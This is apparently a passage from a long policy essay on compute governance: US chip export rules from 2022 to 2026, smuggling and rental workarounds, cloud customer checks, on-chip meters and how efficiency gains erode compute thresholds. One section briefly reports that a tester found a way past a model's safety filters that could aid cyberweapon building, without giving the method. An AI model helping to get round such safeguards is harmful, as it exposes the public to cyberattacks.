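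A proper sample would start from widely ignored rules instead of from controls. Many people have ignored laws against jaywalking and speeding, as well as the tax that Americans owe on goods bought from other states, and governments have responded differently in each case. California largely stopped ticketing jaywalkers in 2023. The EU now requires new cars to warn drivers who speed, while most American states still rely on fines. After a Supreme Court ruling in 2018, states made online sellers and marketplaces collect the tax, which moved the duty from millions of shoppers to far fewer firms.

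Researchers could draw several hundred such rules at random from the statute books of many countries, each old enough to have had 15 or 20 years to succeed or fail. They would measure how widely people broke each rule before looking at what happened next. Two people who did not know the outcome would then score each rule on the other conditions, so that disagreements showed. Laws that copied one another would count as a group. The researchers would also need the dates of every proposal, including bills that died in committee, because those are the easiest to miss.

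If 6% of widely broken rules led to a control, compared with 2% of widely obeyed ones, a study would need about 370 rules of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. Most of the work would be measuring how often people broke long-forgotten laws.

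## What the record means for compute governance

*Compute governance* is the control of AI chips and data centres to steer or restrict how people develop and use AI ("compute" means computing power). It is an infrastructure control, since the chips that train a dangerous model can also train a weather-forecasting model. It is less obviously an escalation. The best-known case for it, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, February 2024), is based on the properties of chips rather than the failure of any rule on what AI produces. Most such rules had not yet taken effect when it was published.

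Their argument does overlap with the pattern in one place. They point out that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and therefore hard to control, which leaves hardware as the thing to regulate. In effect, they predict that other rules won't work, much like the FBI's forecasts about encryption. They also recommend compute controls only for risks that justify acting before any harm occurs, so they would presumably leave most fraud and deepfakes to output rules.

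### Why chips are easier to control than printers or code

Sastry and colleagues call large-scale AI work *detectable* because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in one place. An Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip, needs about 1.4 kilowatts, counting the rest of the server and the cooling. A cluster of 20,000 draws about 28 megawatts, as much as 23,000 American homes, and a power company will notice that. It might not notice the training of BLOOM, a 2022 language model, which used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, as much as 120 homes. Ansari (2026) gives the BLOOM energy figure in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and adds that a power reading alone is not enough to tell AI training from a climate simulation.

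Chips are *excludable* because they are physical objects. A government can deny a buyer chips by blocking a shipment, whereas one copy of a program can supply everybody.

They are also *quantifiable*, because a regulator can multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time to get the total number of operations. An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second (an operation is one addition or multiplication), so 1,000 of them at full speed for 100 days do about 8.6 × 10^24. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. But regulators depend on companies' own figures, and Ansari found no jurisdiction with an independent technical way to check them.

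Finally, the supply chain is *concentrated*. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns.

| Property | Data-centre AI chips | 3D printers | Encryption software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Yes, in clusters of thousands | No, they run off a household socket | No |
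| Excludable | Yes, though chips can be resold | Partly, since hobbyists can build one from ordinary parts | No, copies are free |
| Quantifiable | Yes, in operations | Poorly, since counting printers says little about guns | Yes, by key length, but a longer key costs the user almost nothing |
| Concentrated supply | Very | Somewhat | No, 35 foreign countries had products by 1999 |

The comparison favours chips on every row, but only when they are in large quantities, since a smuggler can carry a few in a suitcase. Chip makers also fail part of Kraakman's test for gatekeepers, because they profit from each sale and cannot see what models a customer will train.

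### Export rules on chips, 2022 to 2026

American rules on chips for China used to depend largely on the buyer. From 2020, an exporter needed a licence to send a long list of electronics to a military user there, while a civilian could often buy the same product without one. Officials complained that Chinese policy encouraged civilian firms to share technology with the army, so nobody could be sure who would end up with a chip. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, required a licence for any chip above certain speeds going to China, whoever was buying, and for advanced chipmaking equipment. Of all chip controls, this comes closest to a case of a failed output rule leading to control of hardware, since the earlier rule on military use had proved hard to enforce.

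The 2022 rule covered chips that were both fast and quick to exchange data with other chips. Nvidia, like Mises's dairy farmers, obeyed the rule as written. It slowed the connections on two of its chips and went on selling them in China. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and extended the licence requirement to more countries. It also blacklisted 13 Chinese entities involved in developing advanced chips, so that foundries (factories that make other companies' designs) would need a licence to supply them, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* explains.

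An evasion exposed the next gap. In late 2024 analysts found silicon made by TSMC inside an AI chip from Huawei, which was under American restrictions, and TSMC stopped supplying another Chinese customer that seemed to have placed the order. In January 2025 BIS told foundries to presume that certain advanced designs were restricted data-centre chips unless the foundries could show otherwise.

The same month, the Bureau of Industry and Security published a much larger rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have set up tiers of licensing for chips worldwide, and it added a control on the unpublished parameters, or weights, of certain advanced models. Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

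The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then loosened the controls in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way for exports to China of some chips for which BIS had previously presumed it would refuse licences. The conditions in the Federal Register include a laboratory test of every shipment, a cap on volume linked to American sales, and customer checks by the buyer to keep out unauthorised remote users. BIS already knew about smuggling when it made this change, so evasion does not always lead to stricter hardware rules.

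On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that the 2023 licence requirement still covered the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The collapse of the worldwide rule had left that in doubt, according to a lawyers' alert, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026).

### The remote-access rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 chip could rent one in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Officials said the new rule was meant to ensure that the chip restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements" (BIS, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to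 American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

Since 19 November exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips arrive. Centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. Chips for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, are exempt.

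The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 15,824, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. A customer just below it could do 10^25 operations in about five months at full speed, or roughly a year at the efficiency of real training. Data centres networked to act as one count together, so a customer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a large cluster between two connected buildings.

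The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a high risk that buyers will divert chips to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS calls the remote-access control "a logical extension of existing controls" and threatens import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. The same document formally repeals the worldwide rule of January 2025.

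| Step | Direction | Did a way round the last chip rule drive it? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022, chips and equipment for China | Tighter | No, this was the first broad rule on AI chips, after a hard-to-enforce rule on military buyers |
| October 2023, more chips and countries | Tighter | Yes, mainly Nvidia's lawful redesign |
| January 2025, duties on foundries | Tighter | Yes, apparently a disguised order for Huawei |
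| January 2025, worldwide licensing | Tighter, never enforced | Partly, but it also aimed to shape where companies build data centres |
| January 2026, licence reviews for China | Looser | No |
| May 2026, guidance on subsidiaries | Unchanged | No, it restated the 2023 rule |
| November 2026, remote access | Tighter | Yes, mainly lawful renting, along with smuggling |

Morrison Foerster describes the trend as expansion "in fits and starts", and the table fits that. BIS adopted three of the four tighter rules it kept in response to workarounds for earlier chip rules, and in two of those three cases the workaround was largely legal. This looks more like Mises's chain of price caps than Volokh's enforcement-need mechanism, because there is little sign that opponents of the first chip rule came to support later ones out of anger at smugglers.

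### How many chips get through

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers took chips equivalent to 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Indictments and news investigations alone point to nearly 300,000, so the lower end of the range is fairly firm but the upper end is not.

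Other evidence also suggests that restricted chips are reaching China. CNAS (2025), a security think tank in Washington, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stated stocks implied about 100,000 H100s, although CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but a gap of $3.2 billion is hard to explain that way. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users, including direct purchase by universities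 and research institutions.

Grunewald (2026) concludes in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. His main example of renting is Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company with close ties to China, which bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese firms.

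These figures show that many chips get past the controls. Whether the controls have failed depends on how much compute China would have had without them, which a count of smuggled chips does not measure. The spam and methamphetamine cases suggested that a control's effect lasts when offenders cannot easily replace the supplier. Chinese buyers have not found another company that makes enough comparable chips, and have mostly turned instead to people who resell or rent out Nvidia's.

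### From chips to a released model

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to order Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, writes that the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

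The dispute was over Fable's safeguards, not smuggling. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way past them that could help someone build a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the tester had found a narrow trick exposing a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and which other public models could also find. In the government's account, a private rule on output (the company's filters) had failed, so the government escalated to controlling who could use the service. Anthropic's position was that the filters had not failed in any way that mattered.

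BIS allowed a limited release of Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the order had also shut out foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries.

The legal basis was doubtful. Rozenshtein thinks a control on model weights would fit export law best, but ordinary users never receive the weights, and the law has not traditionally treated remote use of American software as an export. In January the House had passed a bill to change that for controlled technology. According to an essay for the Harvard Law Review, the abandoned 2025 rule would have created the list entry for model weights. By dropping that rule, the administration had given up the clearest tool for what it later tried to do.

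The order's influence has outlasted it. An executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing" of new models, but OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request, and in July Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that after Anthropic's experience no company could treat such requests as voluntary. The administration finished its framework for reviewing models in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) was still asking which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

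### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

Most people who train large models rent some or all of their chips, so cloud companies are an obvious place to apply controls. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed that these companies secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers are doing and act against those who break the rules. Ansari reports that Heim's team rated the record-keeping "highly feasible" because providers already log chip-hours, power and network traffic to bill customers and detect fraud.

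Verifying what customers do is harder. Researchers have trained software to recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, and it was right 95% of the time across ten kinds of model. Suppose a provider runs 100,000 jobs, of which 1,000 are training runs that a regulator wants to know about, and the software is right 95% of the time on both those runs and the other jobs. It would find 950 of the training runs and wrongly flag 4,950 other jobs. False alarms are less of a problem here than they would be for a 3D printer, because the provider can ring the customer before acting. A more serious problem is that nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who disguise their work.

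Customer checks can also miss training that is split between providers. A customer who needs 10^25 operations could buy a fifth from each of five providers, none of which would see a run above the threshold. Training across distant data centres is slower, but engineers are getting better at it. Janet Egan and Heim suggested that providers count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. That would help here only if the providers pooled their counts.

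President Biden's 2023 order on AI called for American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Customer checks have since returned through export law, first as a condition on Chinese buyers in the January 2026 rule and then as a duty on data centres in the November rule. As with phone companies and robocalls, the companies doing the checking earn money from the customers they are supposed to turn away. A rule that relied on a firm like Megaspeed to check its own customers would have achieved little.

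### Checks built into the chip

Some researchers want to build the checks into the chip itself. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Billing records are deployable now, and customer checks are nearly so. The mechanisms a treaty would most need, such as a tamper-resistant meter on the chip or a mathematical proof of what a training run did, are among the least developed.

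Engineers have proposed three kinds of meter:

1. One design spreads thousands of small locks across the chip, each of which counts down an allowance and stops work when it runs out. Each lock needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about half a percent of an H100's 80 billion.
2. Another puts a guard processor in a sealed case with the AI chip and passes everything through it. One case is easier to protect than 10,000 locks, but a single break defeats it, and nobody has measured how much it would slow the chip.
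3. The cheapest reuses counters that the H100 already has. Engineers built those for debugging, and a determined owner could probably tamper with them.

Ansari argues that a meter need not be unbreakable. A chip could instead show when someone has tampered with it, like the seals nuclear inspectors use. That standard is sensible for a treaty with inspections, but it would not work for smuggled chips, because their buyers will not let inspectors in. The Clipper chip's main check was defeated quickly, which is another reason for caution.

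The timetable may be the bigger obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such a mechanism, and that it would take four more years to spread widely enough. During those five and a half to eight years, other countries may learn to make advanced chips, and the computing power needed for any given capability will fall. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) add in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* that diplomacy can also be slow. The first American proposal for international control of nuclear material came 11 years before the treaty that founded the International Atomic Energy Agency took effect.

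### How fast efficiency erodes a compute threshold

Developers keep finding ways to train a model of a given quality with less computation. If the amount needed for a fixed capability fell threefold a year, a training run that once took 10^25 operations would take about 1.4 × 10^22 after six years (10^25 / 3^6). One card doing 10^15 operations a second would finish it in about 159 days.

That calculation assumes that the rate holds for six years, that the savings apply to a run on one card, that the model fits on the card and that the card always runs at full speed. Real training reaches perhaps 40% of full speed. By the usual rules of thumb, a run of that size would train a model with about 11 billion parameters and need around 170 gigabytes of memory. That is twice what an H100 has, though newer chips have enough.

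The rate of algorithmic progress matters most. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given language-model performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Their range ran from five to 14 months. Over six years, halving every 14 months would cut the computation needed about 35-fold, while halving every five months would cut it about 22,000-fold.

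| Halving time | Operations needed after six years | One card at full speed | One card at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 2.8 × 10^23 | 9 years | 22 years |
| 8 months | 2.0 × 10^22 | 7 months | 19 months |
| 7.6 months (threefold a year) | 1.4 × 10^22 | 5 months | 13 months |
| 5 months | 4.6 × 10^20 | 5 days | 2 weeks |

Later work suggests that the slow end may be right for small runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), found that much of the gain came from methods that save more compute on larger runs. Improvements that also helped at small scale added up to less than a hundredfold between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, six years of progress would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 12, and the one-card run would take about 26 years. The calculation is therefore a poor guide to when somebody could train today's 10^25-operation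 model at home, although it is right that a small cluster will eventually be enough.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, most people can use the model without repeating the training run, on far less hardware than training took. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that one high-end gaming card could run open models as good as the best models of six to 12 months earlier. Publication therefore probably erodes compute controls faster than efficiency gains do. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right control points.

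Meanwhile, Ansari reports that the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, which would make it about 4,000 times larger after six years. The AI computing power sold each quarter has also grown, by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If training efficiency also improves threefold a year, each year's new chips could complete 7.5 times as many training runs for a fixed capability as the previous year's.

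Erosion is a strong objection to using chip controls to permanently deny people a particular capability, but a weaker one to using them to monitor or slow whoever is training the largest models, because those developers will still need enormous clusters.

### Whether controls will spread to ordinary computers

Critics conclude that a government that starts by regulating data centres will have to regulate smaller and smaller systems. If efficiency tripled every year, BIS would have to divide the November rule's threshold of 12 million by 729 to cover the same capability after six years. The new threshold would be about 16,500, or roughly one H100. After the June order, the essay *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* complained that the government was centralising control over advanced computation and increasingly treating AI like a weapon. Some consumer hardware has already been affected. The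 October 2023 rule covered the RTX 4090, a gaming card, and Nvidia had to make a slightly slower version for China.

In a close precedent, the American government loosened its controls on hardware instead of tightening them. In 1996 American companies needed a licence to sell a computer faster than 7,000 million operations a second to civilians in countries such as China and Russia. Ordinary machines kept getting faster, and in 1999 Apple advertised a desktop that the government classed as a weapon. Officials responded by raising the limit, which reached 190,000 million operations a second by January 2002. The limits on exported encryption ended in much the same way, and the Hollings bill on copy protection never came to a vote. Nothing in these cases suggests that governments find it easy to regulate home computers, even when the logic of their earlier rules leads there.

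The precedent may not fully apply. Officials in the 1990s could stop controlling older capabilities because a faster desktop computer did not help an amateur do anything terrible. If a cheap model could one day help a small group make a biological weapon, officials would face much more pressure to control small machines.

As one safeguard, Sastry and colleagues, who support compute governance, would exclude small-scale computing from the start, and current American rules mostly do. The exclusion protects owners of ordinary computers only until a legislature or agency changes the definition of what is covered, but the Bureau of Industry and Security would have to make that change openly, against opposition from the computer industry.

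They also want governments to review their lists of controlled technology periodically. A stricter version is a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Such clauses have a mixed record. The EU's temporary exception for scanning messages lapsed in April 2026 and was back by July. America's export-control statute expired in 2001, but presidents kept its regulations going under emergency powers until Congress passed a new law in 2018. A sunset clause on chip rules would also need to prevent the use of emergency powers to extend them.

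The third idea is to accept that capabilities will spread and to use the delay. Konstantin Pilz, Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in 2023 that the developers with the most compute will usually discover a dangerous capability first, which gives everyone else time to prepare. If a model can find software flaws, for example, defenders can use it to fix them before cheaper models catch up. Compute controls can therefore serve a limited purpose even as they become less effective. But this approach works only if defenders get access to the models, and the June order cut off foreign defenders along with everyone else.

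### Constitutional objections and right-to-compute laws

Bernabei and colleagues doubt that American companies would readily accept government checks inside their chips. They ask who would do the verifying, how the government would protect what it collected, and whether the FBI could demand access to a company's on-chip security. Apple's 2016 fight over the San Bernardino phone did not settle that last question. They suggest that a chip reveal only a few facts, such as whether a training run crossed a threshold, and not the developer's training data.

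Free speech is a stronger objection to controls on models than to controls on chips. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. The Third Circuit's view that purely functional code is unprotected seems to help the government, since people don't read weights for the ideas in them. But Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. If courts protect weights and not chips, officials who want to slow the spread of a model will have another reason to regulate chips.

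A challenge to the chip rules would more likely dispute whether Congress gave BIS this power, the ground on which a court struck down the broadcast flag in 2005. The November rule requires a licence to ship chips, not for the renting itself, which probably makes it easier to defend. Congress has also exempted export controls from most of the usual court review of agency rules. So far the administration has made the reversals, not judges.

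Opponents have begun to write their own laws. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires state restrictions on the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Its definition of computing resources includes hardware, software and cryptography, so it might also make a 3D-printer mandate hard to defend in Montana. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators, has adopted a model version.

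These laws cannot stop federal export controls, because federal law overrides state law, and a later legislature may repeal them by an ordinary vote. They would mainly affect states that try to regulate data centres or local AI use, though Montana's law still lets the state act against deepfakes, fraud and nuisances from data centres. A sceptic of compute governance could still fairly see them as the kind of barrier that Volokh thought might stop a slide partway down a slippery slope.

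### Predictions and what would refute them

Among the 24 controls compared earlier, those with few suppliers and working technology were more often adopted, while those with rich, organised opponents were more often delayed or reversed. Chip controls have all three features. This pattern supports some conditional forecasts, but none is certain.

If estimates keep attributing more than a quarter of China's compute to smuggled and rented chips, the United States will probably add another hardware control by the end of 2028. The most likely one is a check on a chip's location, which a bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would require. But the United States loosened its controls in January 2026, so it could easily add none.

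If BIS enforces the remote-access rule, Chinese customers will probably move to data centres that each offer them slightly less than 12 million units, or to countries outside the five on the new list. Licence records and customs data could show this shift within a year or two. If they don't, that would suggest the rule was either very effective or easy to ignore, and smuggling estimates should help show which. If the shift happens and BIS leaves the threshold unchanged for many years, that would count against Mises's idea that each control leads to the next.

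If training keeps getting cheaper, governments will probably raise their thresholds or stop controlling older capabilities, as they did with fast computers in the 1990s. Raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, as some researchers have recommended, would be consistent with this forecast. The forecast would be wrong, and the critics right, if a democratic government required its own citizens to register or license an ordinary home computer or gaming card.

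If a president again uses export law to withdraw a released American model without new legislation, the order will probably last less than a year. This prediction is based on a single order that lasted 18 days, so one that lasted a year or more would be enough to refute it.

If a government requires meters on chips before outsiders have had a chance to attack the design, somebody will probably publish a way around it within a year of its release, as Matt Blaze did with Clipper. A design that survived two years of open testing would refute this prediction and remove one of the better arguments against putting controls in hardware.
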